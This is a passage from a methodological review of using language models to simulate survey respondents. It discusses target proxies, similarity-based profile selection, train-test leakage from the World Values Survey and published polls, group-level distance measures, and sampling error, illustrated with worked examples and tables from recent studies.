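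This failure differs from the one on Twin-2K-500. On that dataset, a regression extracted nearly three times as much personal signal from the profiles as the language model did, so a better model could gain a good deal from the same data. The eleven facts in the Lithuanian profiles reveal little about what a person thinks about work, so high accuracy from such a profile almost certainly reflects how well the model predicts the average employee's answers.

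## Experiments on what the model is told about a person

Some profiles reveal too much, unlike the Lithuanian profiles, which revealed too little. A profile may contain a target proxy, which is an entry that nearly gives away the answer. Researchers may also fill a profile with the entries that most resemble each test question. Either one raises the score without showing how well the model would do on a subject that the profile doesn't cover.

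### How much one related answer explains

Maria's profile contained a question about fuel prices, and so did her test. Suppose that across all respondents the answers to these two questions correlate at 0.7, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance in one answer that a straight-line prediction from the other explains:

$$0.7^2 = 0.49, \qquad 0.1^2 = 0.01.$$

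The one related answer explains 49 percent of the variance on the target question, while an answer that correlates with the target at only 0.1, perhaps one about trust in the courts, explains 1 percent.

A large number of weak questions does not easily replace a strong one. If $k$ questions each correlate at $r$ with the target and at $c$ with one another, together they explain

$$R^2 = \frac{k r^2}{1+(k-1)c}.$$

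For the other 38 questions in Maria's profile, with $r = 0.1$ and $c = 0.2$, this comes to 4.5 percent. One entry explains more than ten times as much as these 38 combined, even though her profile looks detailed.

The effect on accuracy is just as large. If two yes-or-no questions each split people evenly and their answers correlate at 0.7, then 85 percent of people give the same answer to both, so a program that predicts one answer by copying the other is right that often. At a correlation of 0.1, copying is right 55 percent of the time, only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

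Correlations this high do occur. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) asked 376 US adults how much they agreed with 64 statements on a wide range of topics. The correlations between pairs of statements ranged from −0.65 to 0.76. Ordinary questionnaires probably contain more strongly correlated pairs, because their designers often ask several questions about the same construct.

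### New questions about familiar constructs

A recent study from Taiwan shows how target proxies can enter a careful design. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted a harder test of silicon sampling, the use of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. They said most earlier studies compared only the overall spread of answers. In their test, a model receives one person's answers to some questions in a survey and predicts that person's answers to others.

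The data come from Taiwan's Election and Democratization Study, which interviewed 1,206 people by telephone after the elections of January 2024. Each profile contains five demographic facts and the person's answers to 28 questions. The model predicts the person's answers to 14 target questions, each with about 600 usable respondents. Ku and colleagues chose which questions were profile questions and which were targets before running any experiments, so they could not have tuned the split to the results.

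| Method | Information used | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | Other people's answers to the target | 46.6% |
| Logistic regression | Demographics, plus training on about 960 other respondents | 47.0% |
| Gemma3 27B | Full profile and population shares | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | Full profile and population shares | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Full profile and population shares | 52.1% |
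| Random forest | Full profile, plus training on about 960 other respondents | 58.3% |

A random forest is a standard statistical method that averages many decision trees. Ku and colleagues point out that the best language model reached roughly 90 percent of the forest's accuracy without training on any Taiwanese respondent. But always guessing the most common answer reaches 80 percent of the forest's accuracy. The forest beat this guess by 11.7 percentage points and the best language model beat it by 5.5, a little under half as much.

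The study by Ku and colleagues tests a known person on new questions but not on new constructs, although they describe it as prediction across different constructs. They made sure that every target has at least one "anchor" in the profile, which they define as a question about a related facet of the same construct. For the question of how much a person cares about the presidential election, the anchors are whether the person voted and how closely they followed the campaign. For trust in the executive branch, the anchors are two other questions from the same block on trust in institutions. The models' best result, 67.2 percent on average, came on the question of which party would do most for welfare, and the profile contained two other questions about party competence.

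The prompt also contains the share of the population that gave each answer to the target question. Ku and colleagues include these shares to give the model realistic expectations, and they correctly note that the shares contain no information about the individual. But a model can score 46.6 percent by picking the most common answer listed in the prompt, without using any information about the person. Like the item-mean baseline, the shares are fair to use only for questions that other people have already answered.

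Ku and colleagues did not repeat the test without the anchors, so it is unknown how much of the remaining 5.5 points comes from them. They attribute the best results to party identification, which they count among the demographic facts. Yet the regression that had only demographics beat always guessing the most common answer by just 0.4 points, so most of the useful information must have been in the 28 answers. A good anchor also doesn't guarantee a good prediction. For the question that asked people to place themselves on a scale from independence to unification, the profile included the person's national identity and two questions about the pace of independence and unification. The random forest got 56.1 percent right and the language models only 23.3 percent on average. The forest could learn from other respondents how these answers map onto an eleven-point scale, which the language models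 had to guess.

A profile can even contain the target question. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) built a simulated respondent for each of 1,271 people in the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, using that person's demographics and answers to 258 questions. They registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 questions in July 2026, before the next wave began, so the model could not have memorized the results. But the 2025 survey had already asked one of the 22, whether the respondent's windows had been open in the past 24 hours, and every simulated respondent repeated the person's 2025 answer.

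Here the leak lowered the score. The predicted average was 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as the 2025 average, while the new respondents averaged 0.62. Excluding this question raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual averages from 0.71 to 0.75. Copying an old answer helps only if the answer stays the same, and whether people open their windows depends on the weather. Views on petrol prices should change less from one year to the next, so a copied answer would usually be right.

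Bafna and colleagues also checked whether the model had reused answers from the closest old question. They predicted each new question's average from the 2025 question with the most similar wording, and the rank correlation was only 0.22. This is some evidence that the model did more than copy, at least for population averages. But their baseline matched questions by shared words, and it paired questions about walking and public transport with one about religious attendance. A model that can match questions by meaning could find much better matches.

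### Picking the most similar opinions

In the Taiwan study, every model received the same 28 answers for a given person. Other researchers choose the profile separately for each target question. Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) did this in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, using OpinionQA and a model from the GPT-3 family. They sampled 100 people for each of 15 topics, set aside a fifth of each person's answers as a record, and tested the model on the rest. For each test question, a program found the three or eight opinions in the record that were closest in meaning and added them to the prompt.

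With no information about the person, the model chose the right answer 43 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 47 percent with demographics and ideology, and to 51 percent when up to 16 of the person's opinions were added. When Hwang and colleagues replaced those opinions with the eight most similar ones, accuracy reached 54 percent. The three most similar opinions alone did as well as demographics, ideology and the larger set of opinions combined.

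A real assistant could select opinions this way, as it could with LaMP's old emails, so the selection is legitimate. The experiment shows that a few closely related opinions help more than demographics and ideology do. It can't show whether the model would predict a person's views on a different subject, because Hwang and colleagues took every record, including the larger set of opinions, from the same survey as its test questions. For example, one published prompt includes a question about how important it is for gun owners to take safety courses, and the profile already states that the person owns a gun mainly for sport shooting, sometimes attends gun shows and sometimes visits websites about guns.

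The gains also varied widely by topic. Adding the eight closest opinions to demographics and ideology raised accuracy from 51 to 63 percent on guns and from 44 to 57 percent on views of gender. Accuracy rose by only one point on political views, perhaps because the person's ideology already gave the model most of the same information. It fell by one point on automation.

One error that Hwang and colleagues describe as common suggests that the model sometimes copied a person's answer from one question to another. A Black Democrat had said that the phrase "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe them well. Given this answer, the model wrongly predicted that "supporter of the Black Lives Matter movement" would not describe them well either. It had answered correctly when given only the person's demographics and ideology.

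Researchers still select a person's earlier answers by their similarity to the target question. *SCBO* (2026), a method for simulating survey respondents, lists the most similar earlier answers beside each target question and tells the model to use them as its primary evidence.

A simple way to test whether a model does more than match questions is to compare it with a program that only matches questions. In 2014, Arnulf and colleagues argued that people's answers to a questionnaire are largely predictable from how similar its questions are in meaning. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, turned this argument into a baseline. Their program combines each question and possible answer into a sentence and represents the sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. It then fills in each missing answer with the one whose sentence is closest in meaning to a sentence the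 person has already endorsed.

The matching program was tested on a survey about automated cars (500 people, 22 questions) and one about light electric vehicles (426 people, 21 questions), with different shares of each person's answers hidden. Some of the questions were nearly interchangeable. The first survey, for example, asks separately whether people intend to use an automated car and whether they plan to. With half the answers known, the better version of the program scored 0.41 on the first survey and 0.38 on the second, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In a smaller run with 100 people, three current language models scored between 0.54 and 0.62.

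All three models beat the matching program on automated cars, whether 20, 50 or 80 percent of the answers were known. Their lead was smaller on light electric vehicles, and they had no clear lead there when only 20 percent of the answers, about four questions, were known. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that the models may have learned about the automated-car answers in training, because those data are public and the topic is widely studied, whereas the data on light electric vehicles are not online. The two surveys also differ in subject, so comparing them can't settle whether this explanation is right. If it is, some of the models' lead on automated cars is due to train-test overlap.

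### Removing similar questions, and the case for keeping them

A more direct test removes the similar questions from the profile and measures how far accuracy falls. Ideally, researchers would remove paraphrases first, then questions less and less related to the target, and plot the loss at each step. Ma and Powell tested two points on such a curve. They criticized Hwang and colleagues' method because a model could succeed by repeating the answer to the most similar question. For each of their 64 statements, they first gave GPT-4o a person's answers to the three or eight most similar statements. They then excluded every statement above a low similarity threshold (0.20, where 1 means identical meaning) and used the three or eight remaining ones that correlated most strongly with the target. They trained a random forest on the human answers to estimate how much each profile could reveal.

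| Profile | GPT-4o | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 similar statements | 43.5% | 47.7% |
| 3 dissimilar statements | 40.4% | 44.4% |
| 8 similar statements | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| 8 dissimilar statements | 41.9% | 45.5% |

Chance accuracy is 29.4 percent, so GPT-4o kept almost four fifths of its advantage over chance without the similar statements. The random forest lost at least as much accuracy as GPT-4o. This suggests that GPT-4o's score fell mainly because the dissimilar statements contain less information, not because it can only match similar wording.

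GPT-4o still relied on similarity. For 24 of the 64 targets, the random forest predicted better from three dissimilar statements than from three similar ones, by 3.4 points on average. On those targets, using the dissimilar statements improved GPT-4o's predictions by only 0.8 points. GPT-4o also exaggerated how consistent people are. Many of the correlations implied by its predictions were close to −1 or 1, far stronger than those in the human data.

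The test favored the dissimilar profiles because Ma and Powell chose the statements in them by their correlation with the target among the same 376 people whose answers GPT-4o then had to predict. Kapoor and Narayanan class choosing inputs on test data as leakage, though with only a few statements to choose and 376 people, the effect is probably small. A greater limitation is that someone with a new question would not know which old questions correlate with it. Ma and Powell also compared GPT-4o with chance rather than with the most common answer to each statement, so their accuracy figures partly reflect general knowledge of what people tend to say.

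Even so, these results strengthen the main defence of using related answers, which is that people's attitudes are structured. In the same survey, support for government action on climate change correlated at 0.58 with the belief that more guns are bad for society. Although the two statements are about different subjects, one explains 34 percent of the variance in the other. Ideology links them, as it links many other attitudes, and people rely on such links whenever they guess a friend's opinion. A model that has learned these links has learned something real about how people think. If Maria wants more cycle lanes, a good predictor should use that as evidence about her view of petrol prices.

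The question-specific signal that Ahn and colleagues measured, and that language models mostly miss, supports this defence. It includes everything stable in a person's answers except what is common to all of them, so it includes attitudes that appear in the answers to a few related questions. Those answers are among the best places to look for the missing signal. If evaluators removed every question that correlates with the target, they would also remove most of the legitimate evidence, and even someone who knew the person well might fail the test.

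Whether a related answer is fair evidence therefore depends on the task. For a firm that fills gaps in questionnaires, the anchors in the Taiwan study are an advantage, and its results suggest that a firm with a few hundred complete questionnaires should prefer the random forest. Hwang and colleagues' method is also reasonable for an assistant that repeatedly handles the same topics. But the same score doesn't justify concluding that the model captures a person's values and could predict their views on topics outside the profile. To show this, Ku and colleagues would have to remove every question about the target's construct and find that the model still predicts better than always choosing the most common answer.

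### Whether the record has to be the user's own

In LaMP's tasks, an old text similar to the new input may help because the user wrote it or only because it is similar. For example, a stranger's headline about a football match might show the model what football headlines look like just as well as the user's own would.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization*, separated the effect of a record's similarity from the effect of whose record it is, using six of the LaMP tasks. They added one past record to the prompt: a random record from any user, a similar record from a random sample of all users' records, a random record from the right user, or a similar record from the right user. The similar record from the sample of all users improved results on only two tasks, movie tagging and writing titles for scholarly papers, and worsened them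 on the other four. On most tasks, a random record from the right user helped more. A similar record from the right user gave the best results on almost all tasks.

This is good evidence that ownership matters, but the experiment doesn't fully separate ownership from topic. A scholar's papers are mostly about one field, so even a random paper by the right author is likely to be closer in topic to the new one than a random paper by someone else. Wu and colleagues limited the sample of other users' records to the size of an average user's record, so its best match was probably also less similar than the best match among the user's own texts. Their models were small, with 250 million parameters in the main experiments and 7 billion in a further check.

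The experiments also showed that the useful part of a record is usually what the user produced, such as a tag or title, rather than the film or article itself. In movie tagging, listing only the user's past tags raised the F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, from 0.571 to 0.626. Part of the gain came from fitting in more entries, since each one was shorter. Tags without films can't show how a user judges a particular film, but they do show which tags the user applies most, a simple kind of personal information similar to knowing that someone tends to give high ratings.

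In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test on the same six tasks. Their matched-record control replaces a user's record with another user's record that is similar in content, length, date and relevance to the current request. They did not match on what the user wrote or chose in response, since personal preferences should show there. They also removed records dated at or after the time of the target, along with exact and near duplicates of it.

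Their measure starts from $\ell(S)$, the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the user's real answer when the prompt contains the profile $S$. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Let $S_{-r}$ be the profile without record $r$, and let $m_1, \dots, m_K$ be matched records from other users, with $K = 3$. The user-specific gain from record $r$ is

$$\rho_r = \big[\ell(S)-\ell(S_{-r})\big]_+ - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\ell(S_{-r}\oplus m_k)-\ell(S_{-r})\big]_+ ,$$

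where $\oplus$ puts the matched record in the empty place and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ turns negative values into zero. The first term is how much the user's own record helps, and the second is how much similar records from strangers help on average. Suppose the user's old headline raises the log-probability by 0.05, while three strangers' headlines change it by 0.04, 0.02 and −0.01. The strangers' average is then (0.04 + 0.02 + 0)/3 = 0.02, and the user-specific gain is 0.03. For a whole profile, Liu and colleagues average $\rho_r$ over its records, but they set the result to zero if the profile as a whole does not beat an empty one. Otherwise a harmful profile could get credit just because the strangers' records were even worse.

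They built this measure into a system called ENOUGH, which chooses records one at a time and stops when adding another would not be worthwhile. They then changed the chosen profiles in several ways and measured the gain over an empty profile and a combined quality score for the six tasks.

| Profile | Gain in log-probability | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| User's own records | 0.041 | 100.0 |
| Matched record from another user | 0.024 | 99.1 |
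| User's responses shuffled among records | 0.018 | 98.7 |
| Random record from another user | 0.012 | 98.5 |
| Ownership labels reassigned | 0.011 | 98.6 |
| Another user's whole profile | 0.005 | 98.0 |

The gain of 0.041 means that each token of the real answer becomes about 4 percent more probable. With a matched record from a stranger, 59 percent of this gain remains. That 59 percent may include some personal benefit, because this control appears to replace one record at a time and leave the user's other records in place. Replacing the whole profile leaves only 12 percent of the gain, but those replacements match the content less closely, so some of the loss comes from the change of topic. The two controls suggest that the personal share of the gain is probably between 41 and 88 percent.

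The quality scores make personalization look less important. In a separate test on a similar scale, the model scored about 96 with no profile. If the two scales are comparable, a stranger's whole profile provides about half of the improvement, perhaps because any set of examples shows the model what kind of answer the task requires. More of the user's own history doesn't always help. With ordinary retrieval, quality peaked at five records and was lower with ten. With ten records, the profile made the output worse than no profile in 31.7 percent of cases.

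When Liu and colleagues shuffled the user's responses among the records, the gain in log-probability fell by more than half. Wu and colleagues had found that the correct pairing rarely mattered, except for star ratings. Liu and colleagues' newer and larger model or their more sensitive measure may explain the difference.

The control covers only the 87.5 percent of chosen records for which Liu and colleagues found three acceptable matches. The excluded records may be the most distinctive ones, in which case the control underestimates the personal share. Liu and colleagues also trained ENOUGH to prefer records with a high user-specific gain, so systems that retrieve records by similarity alone would probably show a smaller personal share.

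Survey researchers could run the same control more easily, because everyone answers the same questions. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, researchers would replace a person's eight most similar opinions with another respondent's answers to the same eight questions. If accuracy stayed near 54 percent, the opinions would have helped mainly as examples of how people answer such questions. If it fell to 47 percent or below, the gain would have come from the person's own views.

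## Comparisons with the opinions of groups and countries

A polling firm rarely needs to know what Maria thinks about petrol prices. It wants to know what share of her city, her age group or her country is against raising them. Tests at this level compare two sets of shares, one from the people in the group and one from the model's answers. A common measure is the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|,$$

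where $P(y)$ is the share of the group that chose answer $y$ and $Q(y)$ is the model's share. The distance is 0 when all the shares agree and 1 when the group and the model have no answer in common. Suppose residents split 50, 30 and 20 percent over three plans for car-free streets, and a model splits 70, 20 and 10. The differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Half their sum is 0.2, so a fifth of the model's answers would have to change for the shares to match.

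Total variation distance ignores the order of answers. If a tenth of a group says "very likely", predicting "somewhat likely" for them gives the same distance as predicting "very unlikely". For ordered answers, researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale the predicted answers would have to move to match the group's. Neither distance shows which answers a model leaves out. In an example by Wu and Bodhwani, a group's answers split 70, 20 and 10 percent and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, although the model never gives the answer that a tenth of the group chose.

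The result also depends on how researchers obtain the model's shares. They can read the probability of each answer, count the answers over many runs, or ask the model to state percentages. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tried the last two methods with four models on the General Social Survey. They scored the shares with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure that is 0 for identical shares. Counting one answer per simulated respondent gave divergences of 0.056 to 0.090, while asking for percentages gave 0.011 to 0.023.

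### A perfect overall match with both groups wrong

Even a distance of 0 can hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size and a question with two answers. In the first group 80 percent of people choose answer A, and in the second 20 percent do. A model reverses them, giving A to 20 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second. Over the whole population the shares of A are

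$$\tfrac12(0.8)+\tfrac12(0.2)=0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12(0.2)+\tfrac12(0.8)=0.5,$$

so the distance is 0. Within each group it is

$$\tfrac12\big(|0.8-0.2|+|0.2-0.8|\big)=0.6.$$

If the groups are drivers and cyclists and A is a ban on cars, the model predicts the overall referendum result exactly but reverses the two groups' views. A claim about groups needs a separate comparison for each group, because the overall distance misses this error even though there is no leakage.

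Scoring only the most popular answer is even cruder. If 51 percent of a country chooses A and 49 percent chooses B, a model that always answers A gets a perfect score, although its total variation distance from the country's answers is 0.49. Several tests of cultural alignment, the effort to fit models to the values of particular countries, score models this way.

### World Values Survey questions in training and in the test

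Some of the best-known methods of cultural alignment build their training data from the World Values Survey. CultureLLM takes 50 of the survey's questions, with each country's answers, and uses a language model to write variants with the same meaning. CulturePark generates discussions of the survey's topics between simulated people from different cultures. CultureSPA generates new questions in the survey's style. Researchers then test such models on the survey itself or on GlobalOpinionQA, which draws partly on it.

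Yao, Yi and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *CAReDiO* when they compared their method with these three. CAReDiO has a language model write questions and answers for a country, and keeps those that simulated members of the culture accept and that distinguish the country from others. The paper acknowledges "possible data leakage". Yao and colleagues changed the tests because removing the survey from the other methods would have meant rebuilding them. They dropped the World Values Survey part of GlobalOpinionQA and kept the questions from Pew's international surveys, although their table of test sets still lists all 2,556 questions. They kept the World Values Survey as a separate test to show the effect of the overlap. They also added two tests in other formats: CulturalBench, with 1,227 multiple-choice questions about cultural knowledge, and open-ended questions from PRISM, with quality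 ratings for the answers.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the three rival methods do well only on the survey tests, which would suggest that the models trained with them learned the survey rather than the culture. Their scores support only part of this conclusion. The table shows how often a trained model beat the same model given a simple instruction to play a person from the country. It covers nine comparisons for the rival methods (three methods on three models) and three for CAReDiO.

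| Test | Rivals that beat role-play | CAReDiO beats role-play |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 2 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Pew questions only | 7 of 9 | 3 of 3 |
| CulturalBench, easy version | 5 of 9 | 3 of 3 |
| CulturalBench, hard version | 1 of 9 | 3 of 3 |
| PRISM | 0 of 9 | 3 of 3 |

A leak should have helped the three rivals most on the World Values Survey, but they lost to role-play there in seven of nine cases. They did best on the Pew questions, which come from a different survey, and failed on PRISM and the hard version of CulturalBench. A more likely explanation than a leak is that training on survey questions teaches a model how to answer survey questions but makes its free text somewhat worse. CAReDiO's training texts are roughly three to four times as long as those of the rivals, which may have helped it on PRISM.

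CultureLLM also has only a small advantage over CAReDiO on the World Values Survey, and Yao and colleagues suggest this advantage comes from training on the survey's data. CultureLLM scores higher on only one of the three models, by 65.49 to 65.26. Leakage may still have raised its score. One could check by scoring it separately on the questions it trained on and on the rest of the 260 in the test, which the published scores combine.

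CAReDiO isn't wholly independent of the survey either. Its list of topics includes the survey's own, from religious values to trust, and the instructions to the question-writing model name the survey as an example to follow, although Yao and colleagues say they used only the survey's demographic data. A model trained on the questionnaire could write near copies of its questions. CAReDiO doesn't use the survey's real answers, so its link to the survey is much weaker than CultureLLM's.

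### Training on some polls and testing on others

Other researchers fine-tune models directly on poll results. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduces the SubPOP dataset for this purpose. Its training set has 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with the share of respondents choosing each answer in 22 groups, such as people living in the South. Training shows the model a question and a group and moves its answer probabilities toward that group's shares.

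The test uses about 500 questions from OpinionQA, which also come from the Pew panel. Suh and colleagues left every survey wave that appears in OpinionQA out of the training data, but this cannot by itself keep the test questions out, because pollsters repeat questions to follow trends. A question from an excluded wave may appear, word for word or slightly changed, in a wave that the model trained on. Comparing every test question with every training question would catch such copies, but comparing dates would not.

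Results on a second test are harder to explain by repetition, because its 133 questions come from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The table gives average Wasserstein distances over all questions and groups for the largest model, Llama 3 70B.

| Prediction | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Model with five similar questions and the group's answers | 0.166 | 0.182 |
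| Model with the group label only | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Model after fine-tuning | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of the same respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row is the floor, since even a second sample of the same people would differ this much from the first. Without fine-tuning, the model closes 27 percent of the gap between equal shares and the floor on both tests. Fine-tuning raises this to 57 percent on OpinionQA and 64 percent on the General Social Survey. The gain is larger on the General Social Survey, which Pew does not run, and this is good evidence that repeated Pew questions are not the main source of the gain. It is not conclusive, because national surveys borrow questions from each other.

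The second row of the table also suggests that the training data was not full of near copies of the test questions. For each test question, Suh and colleagues put the five most similar training questions in the prompt, along with the group's real answers to them. If these had been near copies, the model could have reused the answers, but it did worse than with the label alone. This evidence is weaker because the model had to write out its percentages in a set format in only one of the two cases.

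It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from learning about the groups. A model that learned only how Americans in general answer Pew's questions, and predicted the same answers for every group, would also do much better than one that predicted equal shares for all answer options. The evaluation lacks a baseline that predicts the whole population's answers for each group, which would be the group-level version of the item-mean baseline. If the fine-tuned model beat that baseline, it would have learned something about how groups differ.

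Suh and colleagues also report gains for groups that they left out of training, but people in those groups can still appear in the training data under other labels. If the training data leave out the group of people over 65 but include Republicans, college graduates and Southerners, the shares that the model learned still reflect the answers of many people over 65. The result is therefore stronger evidence about a new label within a known population than about a population that the pollster has never surveyed.

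Another group, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), used models fine-tuned on SubPOP to estimate three averages in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*. Two were answers to Pew questions from waves 146 to 149, after SubPOP's last wave, 132. These questions were about whether people live better than their parents did and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The third was daily calorie intake from a national diet survey. The estimates were off by 86 percent on average, compared with 24 percent for a simple baseline that used random answers for the Pew questions and the previous day's meals for the diet survey.

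The apparent sharp drop on new waves is in an average that includes the calorie task, which asks for a list of meals in free text. SubPOP trains a model to choose among printed options, so failure on that task is little evidence about how well the model predicts opinions. Two opinion questions are also too few to judge how well the training generalizes.

Krsteski and colleagues then corrected the estimates with 100 real answers per question. Suppose the model predicts an average of 3.0 for the whole population. For the 100 people who answered, it predicts 3.1, but their real average is 3.5. The simplest correction adds the difference of 0.4 to the overall prediction, giving 3.4. A refined version of this method reduced the SubPOP models' error from 86 to about 3.5 percent. Most of this improvement came from the 100 real answers, whose average alone would already be an unbiased estimate. Across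 all the methods tested, adding a model's predictions helped at most as much as surveying 14 percent more people, or 114 instead of 100.

Researchers also disagree about how well fine-tuning on World Values Survey results generalizes. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, say that earlier work by Cao and colleagues reduced errors even on unseen questions and countries. Chen and colleagues say that the method used in that work still has trouble generalizing.

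### Poll results that a model has already read

Holding out questions during fine-tuning doesn't prevent leakage from pretraining. Pollsters publish their findings by party, age and education, and news sites repeat them. If the pretraining data included these results, the model may reproduce from memory the share of a group that chose each answer. This is useful to someone who wants to know what a published poll found, but it is not evidence that the model can predict an unpublished one.

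The studies that consider this leak mostly judge its likelihood by comparing the dates of the surveys with the end of the models' training. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) used surveys from the United States and Germany. Given when its models' training ended, it calls leakage practically impossible for the American General Social Survey of 2024 and its German counterpart of 2023. It calls leakage highly unlikely for the World Values Survey, but that survey's American and German interviews took place in 2017 and 2018, so the results had years to reach the web.

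Using a recent survey also gives only limited protection against leakage. The General Social Survey, for example, has run since 1972 and repeats many questions in the same words. A model that has memorized the answer shares from 2022 will come close to those of 2024 unless opinion has shifted. To rule out memorization, researchers need questions that nobody has asked before, or questions on which opinion changed after the model's training ended.

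Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have seen older surveys, and they limited their American data to 2016–2024. They point out that memorized results would help a model match the overall share of respondents giving each answer, but not predict individuals' answers. The models matched the overall shares well but predicted individuals' answers no better than a simple demographic rule. Memorization would produce this pattern, but so would general knowledge of American opinion, and their data cannot separate the two.

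Bafna and colleagues' Baltimore test provides the cleanest evidence because GPT-4.1 could not have memorized its results. GPT-4.1's success shows that a model can do more than repeat memorized polls, at least when it has hundreds of earlier answers from the same city. The test doesn't measure how much memorization contributes to scores on OpinionQA or GlobalOpinionQA.

Researchers could test for memorization directly by asking a model for the percentages in a named, published poll and checking them against the report. They would then repeat this with equally predictable polls published after the model's training ended. The gap in accuracy would measure the leakage. Without such a comparison, memorized polls are a plausible source of inflated results in tests on old public surveys, but the size of the effect is unknown.

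### What a group label adds

To claim that a model can adopt a group's view, researchers have to show that naming the group brings its answers closer to that group's. Wu and Bodhwani propose the measure

$$\Delta_g = D(M, H_g) - D(M_g, H_g),$$

where $H_g$ stands for the real answer shares of group $g$, $M$ for the model's shares without a label, $M_g$ for its shares with the label, and $D$ for a distance such as total variation. A positive result means that the label helped.

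Suppose 70 percent of rural residents oppose higher petrol prices. Without a label, the model's figure is 50 percent, a distance of 0.2. If the label "rural" raises this figure to 80 percent, the distance falls to 0.1 and $\Delta_g$ is 0.1. If the label raises it to 90 percent, the distance is still 0.2 and $\Delta_g$ is 0, even though the model has responded strongly to the label.

Three studies from 2026 offer evidence on whether labels help, and their results seem to conflict. Taday Morocho and colleagues found no clear overall gain. They had two models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, answer 31 World Values Survey questions on behalf of each of 2,596 American respondents. The prompt either described the person by up to eight attributes, including age, education, religion and income, or contained only the question. Adding the description changed the share of answers that exactly matched the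 respondent's from 37.0 to 36.6 percent for Llama and from 39.1 to 39.8 percent for Qwen. Neither change was statistically significant. Random guessing would have scored 27.3 percent.

For Llama, the description tended to improve matches for people whom the plain model matched worst and worsen them for those it matched best, a pattern not visible in the averages. Exact matches rose from 34.7 to 36.6 percent for people with low incomes and from 34.7 to 36.5 percent for the unemployed, but fell from 38.4 to 37.5 percent for people with higher education. This is what one would expect if the model's default answers already resemble those of educated Americans, so that a label can improve matches only for other groups. However, the differences are small, and the study used one older model and one very small one.

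Fröhling and colleagues reached a more favourable result in September 2026. They tested six models on the two national surveys and the American and German parts of the World Values Survey. They chose 20 questions from each survey, the ten on which answers vary most and the ten on which they vary least. The models answered once for every respondent, with or without a description, and the researchers compared the share of each answer with its share in the whole survey. Descriptions improved the match and worked best on the questions where answers vary most. Without descriptions, the models did better on questions where most people agree.

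Taday Morocho and colleagues counted how often the model matched the individual, while Fröhling and colleagues compared the share of each answer over the whole population. A model that gives everyone the same default answer will match those shares badly when opinion is divided. Any description that makes its answers vary can then improve the match, even if the answers change for the wrong people. A model that reversed the opinions of the drivers and cyclists would get a perfect score on Fröhling and colleagues' measure.

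One result from Fröhling and colleagues supports this reading. They tried several ways of choosing five attributes for a description, including taking the five survey questions with the most varied answers, whatever the model had to predict. Even these descriptions worked better than none, so variety alone may account for part of the gain.

The descriptions that worked best also contained more than group labels. Fröhling and colleagues chose attributes from the whole survey, so a description could include a person's attitudes as well as their age or sex. The most successful methods picked the attributes that best predicted answers to the target question in the same survey data. The researchers first removed duplicate questions, but a closely related question could remain, and its answer can be a target proxy. The result supports the claim that well-chosen earlier answers improve estimates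 for a population, but it isn't evidence that a model can infer opinions from labels such as "rural" or "Catholic".

Chen and colleagues directly measured how much groups differ in models' answers, using 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. For each question, they calculated how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains, in both the survey data and the models' output. Americans' political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks in the survey data, but up to 67 percent in the models' output. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures are about 10 percent and 60 to 69 percent.

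In these cases a model overshoots, as when one put rural opposition at 90 percent. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model they tested, typically made the gap between the highest and lowest group more than twice its real size. It also picked the wrong group as the most extreme in half of the American comparisons and 72 percent of the international ones. Larger models were no better than smaller ones in this respect. A company that used such answers to choose its customers would often see a divide between groups that barely exists.

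The three studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Descriptions make a model's answers more varied, which helps it match a divided population, but they also exaggerate differences between groups and add little to predictions about individuals. None of the studies reports $\Delta_g$ for plain group labels. Taday Morocho and colleagues included the right control, a prompt without a label, but scored individual matches. Chen and colleagues compared groups without that control. Combining the two designs would require no new data.

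### How small groups distort the comparison

All of these measures treat the survey's shares as the truth, but a survey questions only a sample of each group. If a share is really $p$ and $n$ people answer, the typical sampling error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

When a group is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, the standard error of its measured opinion is 1.6 percentage points with a random sample of 1,000 people, 5 points with 100 and 13 points with 15. A model that predicted the group's true opinion exactly would still have an average total variation distance of about 0.10 from a sample of 15 people, and a less accurate model could score better by luck.

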